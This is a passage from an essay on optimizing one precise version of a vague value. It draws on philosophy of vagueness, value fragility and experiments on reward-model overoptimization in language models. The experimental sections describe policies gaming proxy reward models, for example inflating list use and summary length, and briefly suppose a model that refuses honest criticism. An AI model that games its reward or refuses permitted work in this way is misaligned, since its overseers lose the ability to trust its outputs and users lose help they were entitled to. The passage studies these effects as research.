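so the option that is best under $s$ has a shortfall of at most $2\varepsilon$ under $t$. In the pleasure example, a search between 0 and 3 can lose at most 0.02. If the search extends to 10, it chooses an intensity of 10, while the best intensity under $t$ is about 4.6, and the shortfall is 44.3. The bound depends on the largest disagreement anywhere on the list. Agreement about 99.9% of options guarantees nothing if the search ends in the remaining 0.1%.

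### Extremes that are clear cases

Alexander's essay is ultimately about morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think of morality as a set of rules agree that we should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. A moral system seems plausible largely because it fits such cases. Alexander borrows Nassim Taleb's terms, calling these familiar cases "Mediocristan" and the rest "Extremistan". In Extremistan, following utilitarianism would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and following religious morality would mean spending all our time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

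The essay's title refers to a milder effect. The person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip, but still has a strong one. Alexander doubts that moral systems behave this way, because a universe of euphoric nervous tissue would be abominable from a religious perspective, rather than second best. A train map of the San Francisco Bay Area seems a better comparison. The Red and Green Lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then end on opposite sides of the map, in Richmond and Warm Springs.

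Grip and arm strength resemble the normal model with a positive correlation, in which the chosen option keeps part of its advantage under the rival. On the train map, the correlation reverses near the top. Alexander's examples show that this can happen, but not that it usually does. They also come from rival moral theories, which can differ much more than two sharpenings of one value.

The essay comes closer to describing vagueness when Alexander says his intuitions recommend following all the lines at once, so that following any one of them to its end feels repugnant. But a firm reaction to an unfamiliar case is also evidence about how a word applies. If almost everyone who considers the universe of drugged rats firmly denies that it is a good outcome, then it is a clear case, however exotic, and no function that ranks it first is an admissible sharpening of "good outcome".

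Other extreme cases may be borderline. One commenter on the essay refuses to answer thought experiments in which both options are repugnant, doubts that anyone can answer them well, and would rather steer the world away from such choices.

People usually have to write down the function before they see the extremes. Whether the function is admissible depends on how it scores every option, including those nobody has thought of. It could match all familiar judgments and still give its highest score to something clearly terrible. Tests on familiar cases would not reveal this flaw, but a strong search for high scores would find the terrible option.

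### What an admissible sharpening cannot select

If a function $s$ really is admissible, the option $x_s$ that maximizes it is never determinately worse than an alternative, as was true of plan A in the town's case. No available option beats $x_s$ under $s$, so none beats it under every admissible sharpening.

The same reasoning excludes some catastrophes. Suppose one option on the list is catastrophic under every sharpening and another is acceptable under $s$. The acceptable option scores higher under $s$, so a correct search will not return the catastrophe. For example, optimizing an admissible sharpening of happiness won't lead to a world of molecule-sized smiley faces if a world with some happy people is available.

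The guarantee requires an exact search. Suppose the search returns a plan that scores 9.9 under $s$ and 0 under $t$, and misses one that scores 10 under $s$ and 9 under $t$. If these are the only two sharpenings, the missed plan is determinately better. The search came within 0.1 of the maximum under $s$, but the proof does not limit how much it lost under $t$.

Ties are a smaller problem. If two plans both score 10 under $s$, but the first scores 2 under $t$ and the second scores 9, a search under $s$ may return either. The second is not determinately better, because the two are equal under $s$, but nobody would have a reason to prefer the first. Using $t$ to break ties would solve this. The proof also assumes that the consequences of each option are known, so someone who forecasts them wrongly can end up with a determinately worse option.

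Even when all these conditions hold, the proof doesn't rule out an option that a single sharpening supports. It doesn't rule out the strange meal, which scores 1,000 under one model and 2 under nine others. The proof also doesn't limit how much is lost under the other sharpenings, so with a hundred sharpenings, an option could be best under one and catastrophic under 99. (The count is only illustrative, since there are infinitely many rates between 0.2 and 0.5.)

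### The case for near-total loss

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that a future shaped by values that are almost human could still be worthless. A mind with all our values except a dislike of repetition might replay one highly optimized experience until the end of time. If its values instead left out the wish for feelings to correspond to something real, it might enjoy the feeling of having helped a friend without having helped anyone. If they left out conscious experience, there could be real discoveries that nobody enjoyed. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would make the future worthless, but not that this is true of every value.

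Each of these examples removes a whole dimension of value, like the features with no weight in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. If a future of endless repetition is clearly bad, a function that ignores repetition is inadmissible, so the example has no bearing on what happens when someone optimizes an admissible function.

Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) casts some doubt on that reply. It reports that some of his friends endorse the repetition of optimal experiences, or good experiences inside a machine with no contact with reality. This suggests that these futures are not clear cases of failure, so an admissible sharpening of "a good future" might select one of them. It doesn't prove that the phrase is vague on these points, since the friends may hold a different theory.

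Carlsmith also reconstructs a general argument for fragility. Two value functions may be correlated across a small range of options but not across the vastly larger range that an extreme search covers. An option's maximal score under one would then be no evidence of its score under the other, so its expected score there would be that of a random arrangement of matter.

The argument applies to humans as well as AI, and to small differences in values as well as large ones. If it is right, classical utilitarians who differ slightly about what perfect pleasure is would each regard the others' ideal universe as nearly worthless. Carlsmith explores this conclusion without endorsing it, and thinks that a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

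The weak point, as Carlsmith acknowledges, is the claim that the correlation disappears, because we would need to know when and why this happens. Two conceptions of pleasure probably both require a conscious subject, so optimizing for either one would produce a conscious subject, whereas a random arrangement of matter would not. The random arrangement is also worse under some values than others. Lifeless rock would disappoint anyone who wants happiness but would be acceptable to someone who only wants to prevent suffering.

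Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more concrete reason to expect divergence. They compare three theories of wellbeing. On the first, only conscious experience matters. On the second, knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty matter too. On the third, wellbeing is getting what one wants. All three recommend similar policies today, because money, education and health usually make people better off on each theory.

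A civilization that could design new kinds of minds might separate the three. It could build machines in permanent bliss but without autonomy or growth. According to the second theory, this would lose almost everything of value. Or it could create lives full of friendship and achievement. According to the first theory, this would waste resources that could have supported much more bliss.

Their model of value as a product of factors doesn't show what happens when someone optimizes a similar value, though it seems to support the same conclusion. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, a random future is worth only 0.03 on average, and even one that beats 75% of the others may be worth as little as 0.034. These figures describe futures that nobody has steered towards the best outcome.

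Suppose two sharpenings, $s$ and $t$, share four of their five factors, and a search under $s$ brings all five of its factors close to 1. The result's value under $t$ is then about equal to the one factor that $s$ omits. If the search doesn't affect that factor, its average is 0.5, which makes the result 16 times as valuable under $t$ as a random future. If the omitted factor competes with the others for resources, the search may drive it to zero, making the result worthless under $t$. So the product model magnifies a conflict between sharpenings, but doesn't show that one exists.

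### Whether value levels off

Others expect different values to be easier to satisfy together. In a debate about Carlsmith's essay reproduced with *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one commenter argues that if adding powerful beings with other values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, and it doesn't seem to be. Another replies that ordinary life is Mediocristan, where people's concerns overlap. For instance, almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. That reply seems right, and it means everyday cooperation is weak evidence about extremes. A third suggestion is that a small part of the universe might be enough to satisfy a person's values, which would apply to extremes as well.

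Whether it would be enough depends on how value grows with resources. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a linear view, doubling the resources doubles the value they can produce. The best future then repeats everywhere the arrangement of matter that produces the most value per unit. On a bounded view, value levels off towards a maximum.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose $s$ and $t$ each have their own ideal arrangement of matter, and that under $t$, the value per unit of resources falls off around $t$'s ideal like a bell curve. If the two ideals are $d$ standard deviations of that curve apart, then under $t$, the ideal of $s$ yields $e^{-d^2/2}$ times as much value per unit of resources as $t$'s own ideal.

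Forethought counts 20 billion galaxies as within our reach. A search under $s$ now fills all of them with the ideal of $s$. Let $q$ be the value of the result under $t$, measured in galaxies of $t$'s own ideal. The result's score is $q$ if $t$ is linear and $q/(q+1)$ if $t$ is bounded. In the bounded case, a single ideal galaxy is worth half the maximum.

| Distance between the ideals | Share of best score kept, linear $t$ | Share of best score kept, bounded $t$ |
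|---|---|---|
| 1 width | 61% | almost 100% |
| 3 widths | 1.1% | almost 100% |
| 5 widths | 0.0004% | 99.999% |
| 7 widths | 0.000000002% | 31% |

If $t$ is linear, the loss is small only when the ideals are close together compared with the width of the peak, and adding more galaxies doesn't change the share of value lost. If $t$ is bounded, quantity can make up for poor quality. When the ideals are 5 widths apart, the chosen arrangement is about four millionths as efficient as $t$'s ideal, but there is enough of it to be worth about 75,000 ideal galaxies. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether value levels off before the search runs out of resources.

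Levelling off doesn't help if the chosen arrangement has no value under $t$, because 20 billion galaxies of it would also have no value. It also doesn't lead a search under $s$ to leave any galaxies for $t$. Even if $s$ is bounded in the same way, every additional galaxy raises the score under $s$ a little, so a strict maximizer takes them all. It would reject an equal division of the galaxies, even though that would give each sharpening more than 99.99999% of its best possible score.

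Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are more demanding than they look. The bound might apply to the value of the whole universe, including any distant civilizations. Humanity's part is then so small that the curve is nearly straight across it, so the view behaves like a linear one.

If the bound applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good things with bad. Suppose one star system of good things is worth half the maximum, and one star system of bad things does equal harm. Now consider a civilization that spans $10^{22}$ stars and devotes one part in $10^{22}$ of its resources, or one star system's worth, to something bad. A view that applies the bound to goods and bads separately gives the civilization nearly the full score for the goods, then subtracts half the maximum for the bads. Two sharpenings could therefore differ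 by half the maximum because they disagree about the value of what a single star system contains. They might disagree, for example, about whether a modest life counts as a gain or a loss, because they use different welfare thresholds.

A view that subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the bound would give the same civilization almost the full score. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view is oddly sensitive to small changes in other cases. If goods and bads cancel out across millions of galaxies, adding one excellent star system would turn a future with no net value into a mostly great one. They conclude that few plausible views are easily satisfied.

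A later reply in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* concedes that the more easily satisfied views are "not totally doomed". It also warns against treating a future as barren because it achieves only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value, since even our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve no more than that. A sharpening can therefore fall very far short of its best feasible value under someone else's optimization and still gain a great deal compared with the status quo.

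Familiar cases give little help in deciding whether value levels off as the amount of a good grows. Let $q$ be the amount, and compare the linear function $q$ with the bounded function $q/(1 + q/K)$, which never exceeds $K$. When $q$ is below a hundredth of $K$, the two functions differ by less than 1%. When $q$ is a thousand times $K$, the linear function is about a thousand times the bounded one. If everyday life stays below a hundredth of $K$, ordinary judgments about how good things are fit both functions almost equally well.

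Judgments about gambles offer some evidence. On a linear view, a tiny chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, can be better than a guarantee of what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives. They count this as one reason to take bounded views seriously. But a gamble between utopia and extinction is also an unfamiliar case.

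Their essay assumes that each view ranks every pair of futures, which they call a very substantive assumption. Each view therefore corresponds to a single sharpening, but usage may allow more than one. In their illustrative figures, common-sense utopia achieves 0.0001 of the best feasible value on an unbounded view and 0.8 on a bounded one. If both views are admissible, it is indeterminate whether that future achieves most of the best feasible value or almost none of it.

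## Experiments: optimizing one of several learned objectives

Researchers can have a system optimize one objective and then score the output by another. Most of these experiments treat one objective as "true" or "gold" and the other as its proxy. Sometimes the finding doesn't depend on which objective is called true, so it applies equally to two precise versions of a vague value.

### Random rewards in small environments

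Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied artificial environments such as grids and branching trees. An agent moves from state to state, and a reward function gives it points for each move. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing moves. Let $\eta^\pi(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later moves counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is then

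$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Every reward function is therefore a weighted sum of the same frequencies, just as the town's linear sharpenings were weighted sums of the same two goods. The distance between two reward functions is the angle between their lists of weights, after removing any part that can't affect how policies rank. An angle of zero means the two functions rank all policies the same way.

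For each environment, Karwowski and colleagues drew two reward functions at random and mixed them in varying proportions to make ten proxies at different distances from the first function. They optimized each proxy with increasing strength and tracked the policy's score under the first function. The experiments produced 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the score rose at first and then fell.

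The two original functions came from the same distribution, so calling one of them true was arbitrary. However, the 19.3% depends on which environments and distances the experiment used. It also includes very small falls, and a score that falls from its peak may still be far above where it started. The figure is therefore not the chance that two sharpenings of welfare conflict.

Karwowski and colleagues' explanation is more general than the figure, and the town's budget illustrates it. Suppose the town has spent nothing yet and optimizes $V_s = 0.6x + 0.4y$, always changing its plan in the direction that raises $V_s$ fastest. It first spends on enjoyment and achievement in the ratio 6 to 4. When the 10 units run out, the plan scores 5.2 on $V_s$ and 4.8 on the rival, $V_t = 0.4x + 0.6y$. The town can then raise $V_s$ further only by moving money from achievement to enjoyment, which eventually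 raises $V_s$ to 6 and lowers $V_t$ to 4. Similarly, a policy can improve under both reward functions until it reaches a limit on what is possible, and moving along that limit may raise one while lowering the other.

This suggests a stopping rule. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward function. Optimization stops when the gain in own score per unit of distance moved falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's weight vector. For the town, $\theta$ is 22.6 degrees and the length is 0.72, so the threshold is 0.28. The gain is 0.72 per unit while there is money left and 0.14 afterwards. The town therefore stops when the money runs out, and keeps 80% of the best rival score instead of 67%.

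The guarantee covers every reward function within the angle $\theta$, so the rule doesn't need one of them to be true. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The town's example shows why. Continuing would have raised the score under a third sharpening, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, from 5.1 to 5.5, but the rule stops because the score under another sharpening would have fallen.

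### Proxies trained on a gold model's labels

Language models allow much larger searches, but human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimized a language model against each proxy by best-of-$n$ selection, with up to 60,000 answers per prompt, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

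In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the scores for up to 60,000 answers.

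Under that formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For best-of-$n$, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so if the peak came at 1,000 answers, it would take about 50 billion to undo the gain, assuming the formula held that far. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point.

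Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the data helps. In their model, answers have normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons and the KL divergence is at most $K$, the expected gain over the original model is at most

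$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, further optimization is useless because the comparisons contain too little information to guide it. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-$N$ selection used up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score that each proxy reached grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. That is slow growth. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is large, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 37%.

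Newer reward models can be language models that compare two answers in words. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested them on creative writing, where no answer key exists. Their gold judge was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of the votes it had not seen. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts and used each one to train a story-writing model. One judge with 4 billion parameters, which reasons before giving its verdict, agreed with the gold judge about 83% of the time on human-written stories. Yet the gold judge's rating of the story-writing model trained with that smaller judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by training step 460.

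Judges that answered without reasoning agreed with the gold judge less often on human-written stories than judges that reasoned, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained against them reached a higher peak score. Agreement on human-written stories therefore predicted poorly how well a judge would work under optimization. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Noise could explain that result, but if "good writing" is vague, the better kind of judge may also depend on whose standard applies.

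These three studies share a limitation as evidence about sharpenings. The gold model defines the right answer, and the proxy is an imperfect copy of it, not another standard that could also be right. A fall in the gold score therefore counts as ordinary error.

### Reward models that differ only by random seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared reward models that had equally good claims to represent human preferences. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then trained each of these models five times on the same human preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to their training data. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, judged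 summaries of Reddit posts with 71.4% accuracy and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

Each reward model then selected the summary it scored highest from up to 64, and the other models scored that summary. The table shows the results for the largest size, using scores from models that started from a different pretraining seed.

| Summaries to choose from | Own score | Rival score | Rival gain as a share of own gain | Both models pick the same summary |
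|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – | 100% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.16 | 76% | 78% |
| 8 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 76% | 50% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.35 | 76% | 26% |

Each model is used both to choose summaries and to score the other models' choices, so the average shortfall equals the average own score minus the average rival score. With 64 summaries, it is 0.53. Two models usually give their highest scores to different summaries, but the highest-scoring summary under one still achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement under the other.

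The shared-part model predicts this constant share for normal scores with a correlation of 0.76. Two normal scores with that correlation should agree on the better of two summaries 77.5% of the time, and the reward models agreed 78.1% of the time. The optimizer's own score grew more slowly than a normal score would, so there is no sign of a heavy tail. When the rivals shared the optimizer's pretraining seed, they kept 89% of the gain instead of 76%. On a chatbot task with up to 32 answers, rivals with different pretraining seeds kept between 81% and 84% of the gain.

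Choosing among 64 summaries is a weak search. Eisenstein and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. They scored the results with T5-XXL, a larger reward model with 11 billion parameters. The next table shows the scores for summaries.

| Penalty weight | Optimized model: 3 billion parameters | 770 million | 220 million |
|---|---|---|---|
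| 0.5 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | −0.40 |
| 0.03 | 1.59 | 1.51 | −0.46 |
| 0.01 | 1.73 | 1.43 | −1.78 |

A weaker penalty allows stronger optimization. For the largest reward model, weakening the penalty kept improving the summaries. For the smallest, the weakest penalty gave a worse result than the strongest, which barely changes the summaries. This kind of outcome would matter most for a vague value, but T5-XXL predicted human preferences 79.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the smallest models, so the decline is better evidence of a bad proxy than of a conflict between two acceptable standards.

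During reinforcement learning, same-size reward models' rankings of the trained model's summaries also became less correlated, especially when the penalty was small and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. We therefore can't assume that the 76% stays constant in stronger searches.

### Optimizing the average or the minimum

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several of them should help. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on a gold model's labels, changing only the random seed in the last stage of training. They then optimized either the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to approximate how often human judges disagree.

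With best-of-$n$ selection from up to 12,500 answers, all three methods achieved a higher final gold score than the typical single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the average still eventually lowered the gold score, because one proxy with a very high score can pull the average up. The other two methods did not have this problem. Under reinforcement learning, they reduced the fall in gold score, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

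Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion with human preference data. They chose among 64 summaries by averaging the scores of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. In 90% of cases, T5-XXL rated the chosen summary above the original model's. This fell to 87.3% when the five models shared a pretraining seed, and to 85.3% with a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty, averaging the smallest reward models raised the score from −1.78 to −0.82, still below the −0.34 reached with a stronger penalty.

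Some failures persisted because all five models made the same mistake. About 8% of the chatbot answers in the training data contained lists, among both the answers people preferred and those they rejected. After optimization against the average of the models, roughly half of the answers contained lists. Summaries also doubled in length. Averaging can only correct for mistakes that the models don't share, and the same limit would apply to a set of sharpenings that omits one.

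Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need or to limit the search. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and found that it performed about as well as three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes newer variants that average the models' parameters or send each answer to specialized parts of one model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-$n$ selection on an imperfect proxy must eventually do harm, and proposes a method for choosing how strongly to select. That method needs a true reward to determine when harm begins, so it is hard to apply to a vague value.

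### Why differences between seeds may only be errors

Two reward models that differ only in their random seed have learned from the same judgments, and a seed is not an interpretation of "helpful". When the models disagree about an answer, at least one of them may be wrong. If so, these experiments are evidence about the ordinary optimizer's curse.

The scores alone can't settle this. Suppose that each reward model's score is the true value plus independent noise, and let $h^2$ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from true value. The expected gain from picking the best of $K$ options is $\sigma\kappa_K$ on the model's own scores, where $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that test changes to themselves and keep the best, gives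 the amount by which that gain is overstated:

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

The true gain is therefore $h^2\sigma\kappa_K$. A second reward model with equally large but independent noise would show the same gain on average, since the first model's noise doesn't affect it. The correlation between the two models is also $h^2$. So if $h^2$ were 0.76, noise would produce the same 76% as two exact sharpenings with a correlation of 0.76. The missing 24% was never real if noise explains it, but with two exact sharpenings it is real under one and absent under the other.

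More data could separate the two accounts. Further judgments from the same people should reduce errors, though the results of Aouad and colleagues suggest that progress would be slow. But more judgments wouldn't reconcile two groups who apply "helpful" differently, because each reward model would only match its own group more closely. One could also show people the answers on which two reward models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an off-topic reply that one of their models rated highly. A reward model that rates such a reply highly isn't an admissible sharpening of "helpful", however well it does on ordinary conversations.

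Agreement between seeds also doesn't prove that a model is accurate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model fits data from a randomized trial accurately, but the treatment it recommends achieves nothing. The model has the wrong functional form, and its predictions fail exactly where the predicted benefit is largest. Checking it against a model fitted to a separate sample wouldn't help, because the second model would have the same wrong form.

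The seed experiments are still relevant to vagueness because they show that functions fitted to the same ordinary judgments can choose different options and that, in a mild search, the option one function chooses still scores fairly well under the others. With real sharpenings, the chosen option might score better under the others, since sharpenings contain no errors. It might also score worse, because all the seed models learned from one set of labels. If the labelers preferred one reading of "helpful", all 25 models would have learned it, and comparing them would not show how much is lost by ignoring another reading.

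### Different labellers and different readings

A closer test would use objectives that differ because people, or acceptable readings, differ. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) partly does this by comparing ten public reward models from several developers. Each model scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies ranged from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Because the search covered every token, it found each model's true maximum among single-token answers.

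Two models from the same developer gave different answers. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 preferred "love", and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 preferred "freedom". Both answers seem acceptable, so this pair resembles two sharpenings more than a pair of seeds does. In the published scores, the Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.36, "LOVE" 3.25 and the average token −6.78. Choosing "LOVE" under that model would therefore lose about 1% of the distance from average to best. Choosing "freedom" under the Gemma-based model would lose more. It was not among that model's top twenty tokens, so it scored at least 0.7 below the best score of about 4.6. The average token scored −5.28, so the loss would be 7% or more.

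Single words leave little room for strange options, so these small losses are weak evidence about a search over long answers. Both reward models also made plain errors. They gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups, which Christian and colleagues attribute to how often those words appear in rejected answers in the training data. All ten models' rankings were positively correlated, but to very different degrees.

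*EditScore* (2025), a study of image editing, had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 label the same examples, trained a reward model on each set of labels, and used each reward model to train an image editor. GPT-5 then gave the editor trained with GPT-4.1's labels a score of 5.834 and the one trained with its own labels 5.768. The rival score was higher than the own score, but this doesn't contradict the two-sharpening inequality, which assumes that each search finds the best option by its own standard. That assumption didn't hold here because each reward model only imitated its labeller. *EditScore* suggests that GPT-4.1's labels worked better because they led to more widely spread scores, which are easier to learn from. In practice, how easy an objective is to optimize can matter more than a modest difference in what it rewards.

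Written principles offer the most direct link to vagueness. Some developers train models to follow a list of principles, a method called Constitutional AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that telling a model to be "just" leaves the meaning of the word open. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much interpretations of such principles differ. They turned the principles in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude into 56 rules and asked five language models whether answers in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85%.

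Some of that disagreement is surely error. But He and colleagues also told the models how to read the rules, using strategies adapted from law. A narrow reading of "harm" might cover only physical injury, while a broad one would include damage to feelings or reputation. Both are recognizable ways to make a vague word more exact. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though this varied by rule. Telling the models which reading to use usually made them agree more.

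He and colleagues measured disagreement about existing answers and did not train a model to satisfy either reading. None of the other studies optimizes two readings of one principle, or trains reward models on judgments from groups of people known to use a word differently and then scores each result by the other group's standard. Such tests appear to be rare, although the components for them exist. One could train one model to avoid harm in the narrow sense and another to avoid it in the broad sense, then score both models under both readings as the optimization gets stronger. The losses would probably be unequal, because the broad reading forbids everything the narrow one does. A model trained on the narrow reading could insult people without penalty, whereas one trained on the broad reading would still avoid physical injury but might refuse to give honest criticism. To detect that loss,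 the scores would also have to measure how useful the answers are.

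## Which choice rules permit the one-sided option

Deciding whether anyone may choose an option that is best under one sharpening requires a rule for choosing when value is indeterminate. Measuring how much the option loses under another sharpening is not enough. Philosophers have proposed several such rules. Of the town's three plans, plan A scores 10 under $s$ and 2 under $t$, plan B scores 7 under both, and plan C scores 2 under $s$ and 10 under $t$. Some rules permit A and C but forbid B, and others permit only B.

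### Forbidding only what is determinately worse

The most lenient rule, maximality, permits an option unless some alternative is determinately better. It depends only on how each sharpening ranks the options. It always permits an option that is best under some admissible sharpening, so the town may choose A or C. The town may also choose B, because B beats A under $t$ and C under $s$. Maximality would forbid a plan that scored 6 under both sharpenings, because B scores higher under each.

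The rule is a little too lenient about ties. In a common thought experiment, a person enters a cabinet that scrambles memory and body just enough to make it a borderline case whether the same person comes out. Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, gives Alice three choices before she goes in. The person who comes out can receive \$20,000, receive \$1, or watch Alice's brother Bob receive \$100,000. Alice cares about her own money but not about strangers', and she hates Bob, though family duty makes her value his gains if she has to watch. If she survives, Bob's \$100,000 is best and the \$1 is worst. If she doesn't, the \$20,000 and the \$1 are tied for best, since either goes to a stranger.

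Maximality permits choosing the \$1, because the \$20,000 is better under only one of the two sharpenings. That is absurd, since taking the \$20,000 could only help. Bales therefore also rules out any option if some alternative is at least as good under every sharpening and better under at least one.

Even with this repair, maximality permits many options. *Should you go with your best guess?* discusses the rule for people with imprecise beliefs and accepts that it allows a very wide variety of actions from an impartial consequentialist perspective. The paper attributes this to the ambitious scope of that perspective rather than to the rule, and adds that a counterintuitive rule is no reason to make ad hoc changes to one's beliefs. A similar reply works for values. If usage leaves the planner's welfare threshold anywhere from 0 to 2, a rule that selects one population must get its extra precision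 from something other than usage.

### Picking a sharpening

A stricter family of rules requires an option to be best under at least one sharpening. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) builds on a rule called Caprice, which lets the agent pick any admissible sharpening and choose an option that is best under it. The philosopher Isaac Levi had earlier proposed a rule with the same structure for uncertain beliefs. An option is "E-admissible" if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of the probability functions the agent finds acceptable.

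Under these rules the town may choose A, which is best under $s$, or C, which is best under $t$. They rule out B because A beats it under $s$ and C beats it under $t$, so it is determinately not best, even though it is not determinately worse than any particular plan.

Williams accepts this consequence and illustrates it with a patient on the borderline between life and death. The doctors can give an expensive and excellent treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. If they simply didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. But if the patient is a borderline case, Caprice forbids the cheap treatment, because the excellent treatment is best if the patient counts as alive and no treatment is best otherwise.

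A hedge protects a doctor who doesn't know the relevant fact against a wrong guess, so it has no such use when there is no fact to guess at. This reasoning is less convincing for the town, because people may want some enjoyment and some achievement for their own sake rather than as insurance against having misjudged what welfare is.

Excluding B also requires assuming that only the best option is permissible under a given sharpening. If any plan within 3 points of the best were good enough, B would be permissible under both sharpenings, while A and C would each be permissible under only one. Williams argues in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* that an agent with a determinately permissible option should take it. On that view, the town would have to choose B.

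Whether any admissible sharpening lies between $s$ and $t$ also matters. Levi's set of probability functions contains every mixture of its members. If the town's set also contained every mixture, it would include a sharpening that gives $s$ and $t$ equal weight, under which B is best. Williams rejects such mixtures as ad hoc for indeterminacy. Rejecting them seems right for the cabinet, because no ordinary reading of "same person" makes someone half the same. But a reading of welfare that gives enjoyment and achievement equal weight seems as acceptable as one that favours either.

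Even with all the mixtures included, E-admissibility forbids some compromises. Suppose B scored only 5.5 under both sharpenings instead of 7. A and C both score 6 at equal weights, and one of them scores more at any other weights, so B would never be best and E-admissibility would forbid it. Maximality would still permit B, because it would still beat A under $t$ and C under $s$.

Levi adds the step of choosing the E-admissible option with the best worst case. With mixtures, that is B, whose lowest score is 7. If mixtures are excluded, the E-admissibility rule has already eliminated B, and A and C tie with a lowest score of 2.

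### The case for permissiveness

A critic who calls plan A wrong has to assume that $t$, or something close to it, is the right way to weigh achievement against enjoyment. Usage doesn't settle that, so the critic is taking a side on an indeterminate question. Williams concludes that someone who chooses an option like A is immune from neutral criticism, and compares this with decriminalization, which can protect an act from punishment without making it legal.

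An admissible sharpening respects every clear case and every clear connection, so an option that is best under one contradicts nobody's clear judgement about welfare. Anyone who wants to forbid that option must appeal to something the concept of welfare leaves open. But a critic can say that B is not best without taking a side on anything the concept leaves open.

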